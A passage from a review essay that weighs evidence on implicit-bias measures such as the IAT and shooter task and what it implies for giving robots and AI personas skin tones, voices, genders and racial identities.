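| Do people with a high H also have a high R? | 540, for a true correlation of 0.6 | 85, for a true correlation of 0.6 |

Even the robot shooter game can be used to study average bias across players, and low reliability is no reason to dismiss an average bias that recurs in several large samples. But Addison and colleagues found quite different results for three robot models, so a dependable average for Nao is weak evidence of how players would respond to a hospital robot with another shape.

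Studies of change need a comparison group and far more people than they have usually had. Based on figures from Pennington and colleagues, the change in one person's D score between two sessions has a standard deviation of about 0.35 even if the average stays the same. Sarda Gou and colleagues had 20 people in each group and were looking for an improvement about 0.1 larger than the control group's. Scores might vary less between sessions held closer together, but probably not enough for groups of that size to detect such a small difference.

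Testing more people does not make any one person's score more reliable. Suppose a hospital wants to find out which nurses will be uneasy with a dark-coloured robot. Pennington and colleagues advise using only measures with a reliability above 0.60 for firm conclusions about individual differences, and cite 0.80 as the standard for clinical use. To reach 0.80 with the IAT, the hospital would have to average each nurse's scores from about four sessions on different days, and scores tend to drift toward zero as people get used to the test. The hospital would learn more by letting the nurses work with the robot for a week and then asking them about it.

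## Whether the scores predict behaviour

Even a perfectly reliable score would be useless to the hospital if it were unrelated to how nurses treat the robot. Psychologists have correlated IAT scores with behaviour toward human groups hundreds of times but hardly ever with behaviour toward robots, so the human evidence is the best available guide. In a 2006 study, David Amodio and Patricia Devine found that people's race IAT scores were related to how far they sat from a Black person.

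### Three meta-analyses of the IAT

Greenwald, Poehlman and colleagues (2009), in *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test*, found that IAT scores had an average correlation of 0.27 with behaviour, judgements and physiological reactions, on topics from shopping to close relationships. The average for questionnaires was higher, at 0.36. But for behaviour concerning Black and White people, the average was 0.24 for the IAT and 0.12 for questionnaires, which fits the idea that people hide racial prejudice when asked about it.

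The later reviews *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* (Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues, 2013) and *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior* (Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues, 2018) found weaker correlations between IAT scores and behaviour.

| Meta-analysis | Topics | Reports | People | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenwald, Poehlman and colleagues | all | 122 | 14,900 | 0.27 |
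| Oswald and colleagues | race and ethnicity | 46 | 5,433 | 0.14 |
| Kurdi and colleagues | all social groups | 217 | 36,071 | 0.10 |

A correlation of 0.10 means that IAT scores account for about 1 per cent of the variation in behaviour. Among people with above-average scores, about 53 per cent would also discriminate more than average, compared with 50 per cent if the two were unrelated.

Questionnaires predicted behaviour no better than implicit measures in the later reviews. Oswald and colleagues found that questionnaires had an average correlation with behaviour of 0.12. Kurdi and colleagues, whose team included Greenwald and Banaji, estimated how much each type of measure adds to the other's prediction after correcting for measurement error. They got 0.14 for implicit measures and 0.11 for questionnaires.

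### Why the averages differ

*Statistically Small Effects of the Implicit Association Test Can Have Societally Large Effects* (Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek, 2015) traced most of the gap between the 2009 and 2013 figures to which correlations each review counted. The 2009 team counted a correlation only if there was a theoretical reason to expect it or the study's researchers had predicted it. Oswald and colleagues counted any correlation with behaviour that arguably measured discrimination. The 100 correlations that were identical in both reviews averaged 0.26, while 52 that only the 2013 rules admitted averaged 0.03. When Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek applied the 2009 rules to the 2013 data, the average rose to 0.18, or 0.20 for Black and White people alone.

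Many of the extra correlations concerned only behaviour toward White people, and these averaged about zero. That isn't surprising, because someone can be cold toward Black people and still treat White people much as anyone else does.

The reviews also pooled their data differently. The 2009 team averaged all the correlations from a sample into one. Oswald and colleagues kept them separate and divided some samples into subgroups. This turned one set of 14 correlations into 38 and lowered its average from 0.14 to 0.07. Dividing a sample can lower a correlation when the subgroups differ on both measures. If White participants score higher on the IAT and discriminate more than Black participants, the whole sample will show a correlation even if there is none within either group.

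Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek consider both selection rules justifiable, as does Fuller (2021) in *Do Implicit Racial Biases Have Significant Discriminatory Effects?*, a philosophical review of the dispute. The 2009 rule avoids diluting the average with behaviours that nobody thought the IAT would predict, but under it researchers may describe a correlation as expected because they have already seen it in their data. Someone forecasting how people will treat a robot does not know in advance which behaviours the score will predict, so the lower figures are the safer guide.

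Researchers on both sides also have possible conflicts of interest. Greenwald and Nosek are officers of Project Implicit, a non-profit that develops such tests. Oswald and two co-authors consult for a company that applies research on prejudice to legal cases.

### Which behaviours the IAT predicts

Oswald and colleagues sorted the behaviours into six types.

| Type of behaviour | Example | Correlation (95% interval) |
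|---|---|---|
| Dealings with a person | choosing a partner for a task | 0.14 (0.03 to 0.26) |
| Judgements of people | rating academic ability | 0.13 (0.07 to 0.18) |
| Political preferences | supporting affirmative action | 0.13 (0.07 to 0.19) |
| Subtle behaviour | posture, shows of emotion | 0.07 (−0.03 to 0.18) |
| Response times | the shooter task | 0.19 (0.02 to 0.36) |
| Brain activity | scans during other tasks | 0.42 (0.11 to 0.73) |

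The two highest correlations are with outcomes that hardly count as treating someone well or badly. The shooter task appears here as a behaviour for the IAT to predict, although researchers usually treat it as another measure of bias. Its correlation with the IAT comes from only 300 people, and Laukenmann and Calanchini later found a correlation near zero in a larger sample. Many theories of implicit bias predict that it will show most in posture and other subtle behaviour, but the average correlation was lowest there.

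Kurdi and colleagues also tested this prediction by rating how much control people have over each behaviour and how aware they are that researchers are studying discrimination. The IAT's correlations with behaviour did not vary with either rating, whereas questionnaires predicted behaviour better when people had more control. This is evidence against the expectation that implicit bias affects quick reactions but not considered decisions. The IAT's correlations were also about the same in the laboratory (0.10), online (0.09) and in real-world settings (0.09).

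The correlation varies a lot around the averages. Kurdi and colleagues estimated that in a given setting it could plausibly be anywhere from −0.14 to 0.32. They found no significant link between the IAT and either helping behaviour or how people shared out money and other resources, though few studies had examined either. The studies were also small. Half had 40 people or fewer, and a sample of 40 can reliably detect only correlations above about 0.43.

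Better-designed studies found stronger links between implicit bias and behaviour. Kurdi and colleagues first selected studies that aimed to relate the two, used a standard IAT or a close variant, paired the groups with opposite attributes such as good and bad, compared how people treated two groups, and measured behaviour that closely matched the test. They then relaxed these conditions step by step.

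| Studies included | Samples | Correlation (95% interval) | People needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those meeting all five conditions | 13 | 0.37 (0.18 to 0.54) | 54 |
| Any attributes and any scoring of behaviour | 37 | 0.23 (0.14 to 0.31) | 145 |
| Also other test versions and looser matches | 111 | 0.13 (0.10 to 0.16) | 461 |
| All | 253 | 0.10 (0.08 to 0.11) | 782 |

Poor designs may hide a real link, in which case 0.37 is closer to the truth. But Kurdi and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers may have presented the link as their main subject because they had found one, which would inflate the figure for the best studies. Fuller prefers an estimate near 0.23 for many real situations, arguing that it comes from studies that used opposite attributes and compared the treatment of two groups. However, Kurdi and colleagues report 0.23 as the average once studies no longer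 had to meet those two conditions.

To meet all five conditions, a robot study would have to pair dark and pale versions of one robot with good and bad words, then record how differently each person treats the two versions. A study that recorded only how people treat the dark robot would probably find a weaker link between scores and behaviour.

### Changing the score to change behaviour

These correlations don't show that implicit bias causes discrimination. Where people grew up may both raise their IAT scores and lead them to keep their distance from Black people, in which case lowering their scores would not reduce that distance.

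*A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) pooled 492 experiments with 87,418 people, on topics from prejudice to addiction. It used network meta-analysis, which can compare two procedures that were each tested against a third but never against each other. Procedures that trained people to associate particular concepts, gave them a goal or kept their minds busy changed scores the most. The changes were still often under 0.30 standard deviations, and there were signs that the published figures were too high. Behaviour barely changed, and the changes in scores did not explain the changes in behaviour.

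WashU's release *Change the bias, change the behavior?* presents the tiny change in behaviour as evidence against a causal link between scores and behaviour. But a weak causal link would also produce almost no change. If the whole correlation of 0.10 were causal, lowering scores by 0.30 standard deviations would change behaviour by only 0.03, or about 0.06 after allowing for noise in the scores. An experiment would need roughly 4,400 people in each group to detect a change of 0.06. The results therefore make a strong causal link unlikely but don't rule out a weak one.

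There are other explanations. Some procedures may only change how people perform on the test, as when researchers tell them to fake their answers. Most of the experiments used a single short session. Calvin Lai, one of the lead authors, points out in Medical Xpress (2019) that most participants were university students. He says the existing studies cannot distinguish between the possible explanations.

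Robot studies should measure behaviour directly. Sarda Gou and colleagues found that IAT scores shifted after people talked with the robot Pepper, but they could not tell from this shift whether those people would treat the next robot differently.

### Can small correlations have large effects?

Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek argue that even the correlations Oswald and colleagues found could matter to society, because a small bias can affect many people at once or the same person many times. They give the example of a correlation of 0.14, which could correspond to nearly 10,000 extra police stops of people from racial minorities in New York City each year, out of nearly 200,000. Fuller finds the general argument convincing but notes that the example relies on speculative assumptions.

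Fuller supports the argument with a baseball example that the psychologist Robert Abelson published in 1985. Batting skill correlates at only 0.056 with success in a single turn at bat, but over a season it can separate a championship team from a losing one. Fuller also notes that the correlation between taking ibuprofen and headache relief is about 0.14.

Kurdi and colleagues give an example from hiring. They suppose that an equally qualified man and woman apply for each of the 5.7 million jobs open in the United States in March 2017, and that recruiters' implicit gender bias correlates at 0.10 with their choices. They calculate that men would get 3.36 million of the jobs and women 2.34 million. This overstates the gap, because they convert the correlation into an odds ratio of 1.44 and then treat that ratio as the odds that the man is hired.

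The gap can be estimated more carefully as follows.

1. If recruiters choose men about half the time, their choices have a standard deviation of 0.5.
2. A correlation of 0.10 then means that a recruiter whose score is one standard deviation higher chooses the man about 0.10 × 0.5, or 5 percentage points, more often.
3. Assume that recruiters with a score of zero are even-handed, and that the average recruiter is one standard deviation above zero, as Pennington and colleagues' students were on the race IAT.
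4. Men then get 55 per cent of the jobs, or 3.14 million, and women get 2.57 million.

A gap of 570,000 jobs is still enormous, but it depends on assumptions that a correlation cannot supply.

One assumption is that the score reflects a cause of the decision. Replication Index questions this under the heading "Measures are not Causes". If half of the correlation comes from something else, such as the industries where high-scoring recruiters work, the bias accounts for only 285,000 of the jobs in the gap.

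Another assumption is that a recruiter with a score of zero is even-handed. The correlation shows only that recruiters with higher scores choose men more often than recruiters with lower scores. If recruiters with an average score were even-handed, those above would favour men, those below would favour women, and the overall gap would be zero. This weakens the comparison with baseball, where the same batter has the same skill at every turn. A job applicant meets many recruiters, whose differences tend to cancel out, so the applicant's prospects depend on the average bias, which the correlation does not measure.

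The argument also depends on small disadvantages adding up, and how much they do depends on how many of the decisions a person must win. Suppose a woman has a 45 per cent chance of success in each of five decisions and a man has 55 per cent. If each must win all five, as in a series of promotions, he is 2.7 times as likely to reach the top (5.0 against 1.8 per cent). If each needs only one success, as with five job applications, the chances are 98 per cent for him and 95 per cent for her.

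Oswald's team replied to Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek in *Using the IAT to Predict Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* (2015), maintaining that IAT scores "are not good predictors" of discrimination however researchers code the data. They accept that small harms can accumulate in principle, but object to assuming that the harms in IAT studies accumulate. Fuller answers with evidence from outside the laboratory. Swedish employers with more negative implicit attitudes to Arab and Muslim men offered them fewer interviews (a correlation of 0.11), and American doctors with more anti-Black bias did more of the talking in appointments with Black patients. He finds it plausible that such disadvantages build up over a lifetime, but accepts that the evidence does not establish that implicit bias causes them.

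For robots, the argument would apply best to a machine that many people meet often, such as a delivery robot. Its designers would first need to know whether people on average treat the dark version worse, and they can measure that directly without an IAT.

### What the shooter task leaves out

A shooter-task score is supposed to reflect how people decide whether to use force. The psychologist Joseph Cesario argues that such experiments leave out much of what shapes real decisions, a problem he calls the missing forces flaw. American police trainers teach officers to consider how serious the crime is, how much the suspect is resisting and how likely someone is to get hurt. Research on real shootings also points to sudden movements, ignored commands and suspects who come closer. In the shooter task, the man stands still and says nothing, so players can respond to little besides his race and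 the object in his hand.

Police simulators include more of these cues. Officers face a life-size video and fire a laser weapon, and the suspect reacts to what they do. Lois James and her colleagues have consistently found no significant bias toward shooting Black suspects among officers in simulators. This is a serious problem for treating the shooter task as a small-scale version of police work, since adding realism seems to remove the bias.

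But it takes a lot of data to show that a bias is absent. Researchers would need about 1,350 decisions about each group to detect that officers shoot 10 per cent of unarmed Black suspects and 7 per cent of unarmed White ones, and interactive scenarios take much longer than trials in the shooter task. Officers in a simulator also know that someone is judging them, and may take particular care when the suspect is Black. The simulator results are therefore better evidence against a large bias than against a small one.

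Jasperse, Stillerman and Amodio (2022), in *Missing context from experimental studies amplifies, rather than negates, racial bias...*, agree that the laboratory leaves out context. But they argue that the missing context includes biased institutions and is more likely to widen racial disparities than to remove them. The New York figures show how this could happen. On average, police there stopped Black residents at a rate 38 per cent higher than White residents of the same precinct. If officers were equally likely to shoot in every stop, whatever the person's race, they would still shoot Black residents at a 38 per cent higher rate. A shooter task could not detect this disparity, because it begins when the officer and the suspect are already facing each other.

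Cesario's objection is even stronger for robots. A player in Addison and colleagues' game saw a motionless Nao with a gun or a soda can. Someone who meets a robot in a hospital can see where it is going and what it is carrying, and can usually ask a nurse what it is for. The robot's colour is only one of the things that could influence them. Jasperse and colleagues' reply also applies less directly to robots, which have no equivalent of neighbourhoods that the police patrol more heavily. Context could still add to a bias, for instance if a company gave only its cleaning robots dark shells.

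### Behaviour toward robots and avatars

The clearest link between an implicit score and behaviour toward a robot comes from Spatola and Wudarczyk's experiment, published in the *International Journal of Social Robotics*. The participants were 37 students at a French university, with an average age of 19. On each of 160 trials, a student saw the word "human" or "robot" for half a second and then decided whether another word named an emotion. Some words named emotions that people also attribute to animals, such as anger, and others named emotions that people tend to consider uniquely human, such as guilt.

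People attribute uniquely human emotions less readily to members of other groups than to members of their own. Spatola and Wudarczyk therefore scored each student by how much longer they took to recognise words like "guilt" after "robot" than after "human". On average the students were slower after "robot", and those with a larger delay reported more negative attitudes to robots on a questionnaire.

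The students then met Nao. The experimenter asked each of them to switch it off and left the room. The robot then begged the student not to, saying it was afraid it would not wake up again. Twenty-three students switched it off and 14 did not. Students with a larger delay were more likely to switch it off (p = 0.023). When Spatola and Wudarczyk put the delay and the questionnaire into one model, only the delay was a significant predictor.

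The researchers conclude that the implicit measure predicts behaviour better than the questionnaire, but the difference is small. Guessing that every student would switch the robot off would have been correct for 23 of the 37, or 62 per cent. The questionnaire did no better, and the implicit score was correct for 25. The two together were correct for 29, but the researchers fitted the model to the same students whose behaviour it then classified, which inflates its accuracy.

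Spatola and Wudarczyk chose a sample size to detect the average delay, but it is too small to measure a link between the delay and behaviour with any precision. The questionnaire was also at a disadvantage in the comparison because it asked about robots in general. Asking the students whether they would switch off a robot that begged them not to might have predicted their choice better than either measure. Switching off Nao also may not have been antisocial, because the students were doing what the experimenter had asked.

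The experiment did not involve race or gender. For race, the nearest evidence is a 2008 virtual reality study by Ron Dotsch and Daniël Wigboldus, in which Dutch participants kept a greater distance from avatars that looked Moroccan than from avatars that looked White. This tendency was related to participants' implicit associations with Moroccans. The result is close to bias transfer in the strong sense, because a measure of bias toward a human group predicted how people behaved toward computer-generated figures. But those avatars depicted people, and participants may treat a virtual man at a bus stop as a stand-in for a real person more readily than they would a brown plastic robot.

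No published study appears to have used a shooter-task or IAT score to predict how close people stand to a racialized robot, or whether they trust it, follow its advice, help it or abuse it. The same seems true of chatbots with racialized names or voices. The YouTube comments that Strait and colleagues studied are real abuse of racialized robots, but nobody knows how the commenters would have scored on an implicit measure.

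### What fieldwork can show

Obadia told Scientific American that laboratory findings may not hold when research moves "from images to embodied robots" and from online questionnaires to observation. He has not found race to be a significant factor in his own ethnographic fieldwork, which involves watching people in their normal surroundings and noting what they do and say.

Fieldwork of this kind is a good way to find out what matters to people, because the researcher does not decide in advance what to measure. If people often refused help from dark robots or made racist jokes about them, an anthropologist would probably notice. Fieldworkers can also observe the kind of behaviour designers care about directly, instead of inferring it from key presses.

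Small differences are harder to notice. If people helped a pale robot stuck at a door in 50 per cent of encounters and a dark one in 45 per cent, researchers would need to record about 1,560 encounters with each robot to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. An observer could not see it by watching a few dozen. Observers also rarely see robots of different colours to compare, since only about 2 per cent of the humanoid robots that Sparrow counted were black or brown. Obadia's experience is therefore evidence against large, open racial bias toward the robots now in use, but it is weak evidence of how people would treat a dark robot beside an identical pale one.

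A field experiment would combine the strengths of both approaches. Researchers could put one robot in a corridor, randomly assign it a dark or a pale shell each day, and record how far from it people walk and whether they help it. Passers-by would not know that anyone was studying race, and the shell would be the only systematic difference between the two sets of days.

### What a few milliseconds could stand for

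Almost nothing that people do with robots depends on a delay as short as the 6.5 milliseconds in the robots-only game. A driver travelling at 50 kilometres an hour who brakes 6.5 milliseconds late for a delivery robot travels 9 centimetres further. Most encounters with robots allow more time to respond, and someone deciding whether to take a medicine cup from a robot has several seconds.

The nearest everyday equivalent to the shooter task is quickly judging whether a robot is dangerous, as when a factory worker with a hand over an emergency stop button has to decide whether a robot arm is moving normally. Even there, the delay matters less than a wrong decision, and Addison and colleagues found no racial difference in accuracy.

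The delay may also reflect an association between dark robots and danger, which could lead people to step back from a dark robot, refuse to share a lift with it or call security when it approaches. These responses take seconds and have real consequences. To test this, researchers would need the same people to play the game and meet both a dark and a pale robot. Because the game's scores are noisy, a true correlation of 0.3 between the scores and stepping back would show up as about 0.13, and the study would need around 430 people to detect it.

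## What the findings support in the design of robots and AI personas

Someone who chooses a robot's colour for a product or a workplace can take as long as they like, so experiments in which people make such a choice are closer to a design decision than any timed game. In the closest one, He and colleagues had 1,038 Americans pick robots for four jobs.

### Picking a robot for a job

In the first of two experiments, 421 people saw pictures of a building site, a hospital, a home tutoring session and a sports field, with nobody in them. For each place they chose one of six robots that differed only in colour. Four of the colours were skin tones sampled from photographs of faces, and the other two were silver and teal. The table shows the percentage of people who chose each colour.

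| Job | Light | Medium | Brown | Dark | Silver | Teal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 8.8 | 7.8 | 11.9 | 19.0 | 23.0 | 29.5 |
| Tutoring | 23.5 | 9.3 | 5.5 | 6.7 | 24.5 | 30.6 |
| Hospital | 27.9 | 15.0 | 7.6 | 4.3 | 21.5 | 23.6 |
| Sports | 8.1 | 8.1 | 15.2 | 20.0 | 24.5 | 24.2 |

Silver and teal together received half of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. The hospital was the only setting where a skin tone was the most popular single colour. When people picked a skin tone, the one they picked depended heavily on the job. Of those who chose a skin-toned robot for the hospital, 51 per cent took the light one and 8 per cent the dark one, compared with 19 and 40 per cent for the building site.

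Choices also varied with the participant's race, but people did not simply favour robots of their own colour. Asian (38 per cent) and Latino participants (36 per cent) chose the light robot for the hospital most often, and White participants (17 per cent) least often. Black (32 per cent) and White participants (27 per cent) chose the dark robot for the building site about three times as often as Latino and Asian participants. With about 105 people in each group, these percentages have margins of error of up to 10 points. He and colleagues did not directly test whether the effect of the job depended on the participant's race. They write that Black participants' preference for dark robots was 133 per cent higher than Asian participants', but in their regression the odds were only 57 per cent higher, a difference that could be due to chance.

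Each person saw robots at only one of five levels of human-likeness, from an immobile machine without limbs to a full human outline. In the regressions, human-likeness had no significant effect on any colour choice. He and colleagues nevertheless describe a peak at the middle level, where about 42 per cent chose the light robot for the hospital, and conclude that moderately human-like robots attract the most bias. Their regression could not have detected such a peak, because it included human-likeness only as a straight-line trend. But the 42 per cent figure comes from about 84 people, and with five levels, six colours and four jobs, a few percentages will stand out by chance.

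### Seeing a human worker first

The second experiment tested priming by showing another 617 people the same places with a worker in the picture. In two of the four scenes, the worker's race fitted a common stereotype about the job: a Latino construction worker, a White hospital worker, an Asian tutor or a Black sports professional. In the other two, it did not. He and colleagues counted how often people chose the robot whose skin tone matched the worker's.

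In *Why That Robot?*, the companion paper by He, Zhang and Barfield (2026), people chose the robot that matched the worker in 19.2 per cent of scenes with a typical worker and 6.9 per cent of scenes with an atypical one. Within the second experiment, a regression found that the odds of a match were 5.93 times as high with a typical worker as with an atypical one. Scientific American wrongly reported that people were nearly six times more likely to match the worker than the first group of participants, who saw no worker.

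That difference matters because people in the first experiment already preferred the "typical" colours. Averaging their choices over the four jobs gives a baseline.

| | Colour of the typical worker | Colour of the atypical worker |
|---|---|---|
| No worker in the picture | 17.3% | 7.8% or 6.7% |
| Worker in the picture | 19.2% | 6.9% |

Atypical workers have two baselines because the papers describe them differently. In the conference paper, the atypical hospital worker is Latino and the atypical tutor is Black. The companion paper's methods section reverses these, although its results mention a Latino hospital worker. The gap between typical and atypical colours is large under either description, and nearly all of it existed before participants saw a worker.

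Seeing a picture of a typical worker raised matching choices by about 2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Among people who chose a skin tone, the rise was larger, from about 35 to 41 per cent. The pictures may have had some effect, but the odds ratio of 5.93 mostly reflects the jobs. By He and colleagues' counts, priming lowered the share of choices that went to skin-toned robots from about 50 to 46 per cent, though they write that it cut the choice of these robots by 91 to 95 per cent.

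### Clean white and hard-wearing brown

After each choice, participants wrote down their reason. He and colleagues sorted 4,146 of these answers into five categories, using an AI model that had agreed with human coders on 83 of 100 test answers.

| Kind of reason | Share |
|---|---|
| Function, such as hiding dirt or suiting the workplace | 52.2% |
| Feelings, such as looking friendly or calming | 22.0% |
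| Personal taste or no particular reason | 14.5% |
| Robots should look like machines | 10.2% |
| Identity, such as matching the usual race of workers | 1.2% |

He and colleagues suspect that many of the practical reasons people gave were rationalisations of choices they had already made because of stereotypes. Another possibility is that people meant what they wrote, since hospitals do use white surfaces so that dirt shows, and brown does hide mud. If so, choosing a light-coloured robot for a hospital has nothing to do with race.

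The written reasons can't settle whether stereotypes drove participants' choices of colour. Participants gave practical reasons for whichever colour they picked. Some called a light construction robot strong and durable, while others said a brown one would hide the dust. We would expect this if stereotypes drove the choices, but also if people picked a colour they liked and then had to give a reason. Each answer also went into only one category, so an answer that mentioned both dirt and race might not count as a reason about identity.

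Even in the hospital, only 6.8 per cent of reasons concerned cleanliness, compared with 29.0 per cent for looking professional and 29.7 per cent for looking approachable. This weakens the purely practical explanation, since ideas about who looks professional can easily be influenced by race. Concern about dirt also can't explain why people preferred light robots as tutors. But people may find pale objects friendlier and dark ones tougher without thinking of human groups. One participant seems to have seen the brown robot as orange rather than as having a skin tone, and chose it because workers would easily notice it on a building site.

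The choices at different levels of human-likeness are better evidence. If people chose light hospital robots because they pictured White nurses, the preference should have been weakest for the limbless machine, which looks least like a nurse. If they chose light robots because white suits a hospital, the preference should have been equally strong at every level. The regressions are closer to the second pattern but too noisy to rule out the first. A good follow-up would have people choose colours for a robot and for a toolbox or medicine trolley. If a colour preference were stronger for the robot, something other than dirt would have to explain the difference.

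For a manufacturer, the effect of buyers' choices matters as well as the motive. If 1,000 hospitals and 1,000 building firms each ordered one skin-toned robot and chose as the participants did, the hospitals would get 509 light robots and 78 dark ones, and the building firms 185 light and 400 dark. Whatever the buyers intended, visitors would see more light robots than dark ones in the hospitals, and the reverse at the building firms.

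### Sparrow's dilemma

Sparrow argues in *Robotics has a race problem* that the lack of racial variety among humanoid robots is hard to fix. Designers risk accusations of racism if they make nearly all of them white. But if they make some robots look Black or Brown, they produce machines that obey orders and resemble people whose ancestors were enslaved. Sparrow finds it questionable to represent anyone as a slave, and especially people with that history.

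The second half of the dilemma becomes worse if a robot's colour depends on its job. Sparrow imagines a world in which teaching robots are always White, shoeshine robots always Black and robot butlers always Brown. The choices in He and colleagues' experiment suggest a milder version of this.

Sparrow sees one solution in building robots that people struggle to assign a race to. He suggests giving them colours that no human has, or bodies that aren't remotely humanoid.

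Non-human colours have the best evidence among the options, though it shows only that they are popular. Participants chose silver or teal so often that a company would probably lose few customers by offering only such colours. He and colleagues recommend a finish like metallic silver for very human-like robots. As the robots became more human-like, the share of people who wrote that a robot should be neutral or should not have a human skin tone rose from 2.5 to 10.6 per cent.

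But He and colleagues did not ask what race, if any, people saw in the silver and teal robots. Sparrow suspects that people see silver robots as White, and worries that they could see any non-white robot in a service job as Black or Brown. Asking people to describe the robots in their own words would show whether either happens. Meanwhile, a non-human colour is a cheap and sensible default, as long as robot makers don't advertise it as a cure for bias.

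Making robots less human-like has greater drawbacks, and the evidence for it is weaker. Colour choices did not clearly depend on human-likeness, and in Addison's shooter game the clearest delay for a black robot came with the model the researchers had expected to look most mechanical. Sparrow points out that a humanoid shape is also practical, because homes and workplaces are built for human bodies and people can read a humanoid robot's gestures.

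A wider range of skin tones would answer the complaint that robots are nearly all white. The finding that brown robots removed the shooter bias is too weak to support such a policy, and a wider range would not stop buyers from choosing different colours for different jobs. A manufacturer could prevent that by sending every kind of workplace the same mix of colours. Because the proportions would be equal, a robot's colour would be unrelated to its job, whatever people's psychology. The robots would all still be servants, so Sparrow's deeper worry would remain.

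If users choose a design, they will choose according to whatever associations they hold. The same applies when a company asks a crowd. Van Rijn and colleagues had 803 people adjust sliders until a synthetic voice suited the picture of a robot. This is an efficient way to find a voice that people think fits, but the researchers warn that matching a deep voice with a knowledgeable character, for example, could reinforce existing biases. If people expect experts to sound male, they will collectively choose a male-sounding voice for an expert robot.

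### Matching the machine to the person

Sparrow's point that a robot's race could affect how patients respond to it also applies outside medicine. He writes that sending a White robot to police a Black neighbourhood could look like a provocation. This suggests giving people robots that resemble them.

In *Skin-Deep Bias*, Lau, Stark and colleagues (2026) tested matching between applicants and an AI job interviewer. They analysed data from 215 Black and White men and women in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States. Each person spoke for about three minutes with a photorealistic avatar that was Black or White and male or female. A language model produced the avatar's replies in real time. The job was in customer support, and the avatar that interviewed each applicant then rejected them in a recorded message.

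Matching the avatar to the applicant did not raise trust. Average trust was between 5.44 and 5.53 on a seven-point scale whether the avatar shared the applicant's race, gender, both or neither. After the rejection, people whose avatar was of the other race agreed more that their ethnicity had influenced their treatment than people whose avatar shared their race (2.19 against 1.82 on a five-point scale). Ratings of the outcome's fairness followed a less expected pattern.

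| Avatar shares the applicant's | Fairness of the outcome (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| race and gender | 2.92 |
| neither | 2.90 |
| gender only | 2.64 |
| race only | 2.62 |

Lau and colleagues suggest that mixed cues make people look harder at the interviewer. This is possible, but the pattern should be replicated before anyone designs around it. The researchers tested about a dozen outcomes, and the p-values for these two results were 0.027 and 0.030. Even if identity made no difference, one significant result in twelve tests would be unsurprising, and each of these two appeared alongside null results.

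The avatars' race had its own effect, opposite to the bias that Sparrow fears. Participants rated the Black avatars as more reliable and competent than the White ones (5.64 against 5.28 on the seven-point scale) and were more willing to have another AI interview after meeting one. Perhaps participants were careful not to seem prejudiced. But there were only four avatars, one for each combination of race and gender, and some faces may have been more appealing than others.

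Matching also requires a company to know or guess its users' race. In interviews for *Stereotypically Yours* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), one user of AI companions worried that a chatbot might infer his race from his data and tailor its answers to it. Another pointed out that a resemblance designed to win trust may lead people to trust the machine too much. Matching did not increase trust in the best test so far, so these drawbacks are hard to justify.

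### Voices, names and faces for AI personas

A robot can be given a color that no person has, such as teal, but a voice always has a pitch and an accent. *Exploring How Agent Voice Accents Shape Human-AI Collaboration in K-12 Group Learning* (2026) describes Phoenix, an AI agent that took part in group work with a British or a Black accent, among others, or with no voice. People generally based their idea of Phoenix's race on its accent. Most of those who never heard it assigned no race, but two assumed that it was White or European, so text is not reliably neutral either.

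A persona's gender can affect how much people cooperate with it. Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025), in *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. The 2024 preprint reports that the 402 participants cooperated 55.0 per cent of the time with AI partners labelled female, 48.5 per cent with those given no gender, and 40.3 per cent with those labelled male. The preprint describes these gender biases as stronger toward AI than toward humans, but the published article describes them as similar for both.

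This is better evidence of bias transfer than most reaction-time experiments with robots, because the outcome is a decision and a label doesn't make a gun harder to see or change a photograph. The gap of nearly 15 percentage points is also large, but it may not be a good reason to make every assistant female. People may cooperate more with a "female" AI because they expect women to be obliging, and a company that relies on that expectation also reinforces it.

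Designers face a gendered version of Sparrow's dilemma. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) describes a team that gave a male voice to an AI that facilitates live events. A faculty member asked whether users could have a female voice instead. If the two versions behave identically, users can only choose by gender. But if the team makes the female version warmer or more deferential, it builds a stereotype of women into the personality. Critics have long objected that assistants with female voices present women as servants.

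Commercial AI voices offer little variety. In *Sexualised synthetic personas encode and amplify gendered power asymmetries through voice*, Ross, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) played listeners sexualised AI voices from a popular commercial platform. Listeners more often described the female-sounding voices as submissive, and the male-sounding ones as dominant or in positive terms. But such results depend on the voices chosen. In *Exploring the Interplay Between Voice, Personality, and Gender in Human-Agent Interactions* (2026), a group of 195 listeners could tell an extroverted female voice from an introverted one, while another group of 193 could not with male voices. The introverted male voice had a noticeable accent from the American South, which could explain the failure just as well as gender could.

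*Computational Cognitive Modeling to understand the effects of Racializing AI* (Dulam and Dancy, 2025) reports an experiment on the race associated with an AI partner. The 935 people in the analysis played a game in which they could catch a pig with the partner's help for 25 points or leave early for 5. Some read that the AI had learned by observing Black people, others that it had learned from White people, and some of these also saw a photograph. A control condition never mentioned race. Every partner actually used the same simple path-finding program.

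The description made no significant difference to scores overall (p = 0.12), and people caught the pig 60 to 70 per cent of the time in every condition. The effect of the description did vary significantly with the participant's race. Dulam and Dancy report that participants who were neither Black nor White viewed the "White" AI more favourably than the "Black" one. But the detailed pattern is uncertain, because seven conditions and three groups of participants make 21 combinations, with 32 to 48 people in each.

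Unlike a coloured shell, the model behind an AI persona may also act out a stereotype. Wang and colleagues had three language models answer two personality questionnaires as a person of a given race, gender, age and income. In all three models, Asian male personas scored higher for submissiveness than White male ones, by 5 to 12 points on a scale from 16 to 80. In two of them, Black male personas also scored higher for aggression than White male ones, by 8 and 21 points on a scale from 29 to 145. The third, GPT-5-nano, showed no reliable difference between Black and White men.

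Wang and colleagues then had 12 users of AI companions chat with two versions of a companion whose race they had selected. The researchers instructed one version to bring up its race and the other not to claim any. Most participants preferred the second, and some thought it played the chosen race better. These users were reading race into answers that contained none, so a company can't fully control how people see a persona by controlling what it says. Twelve interviews are too few to show how common this is.

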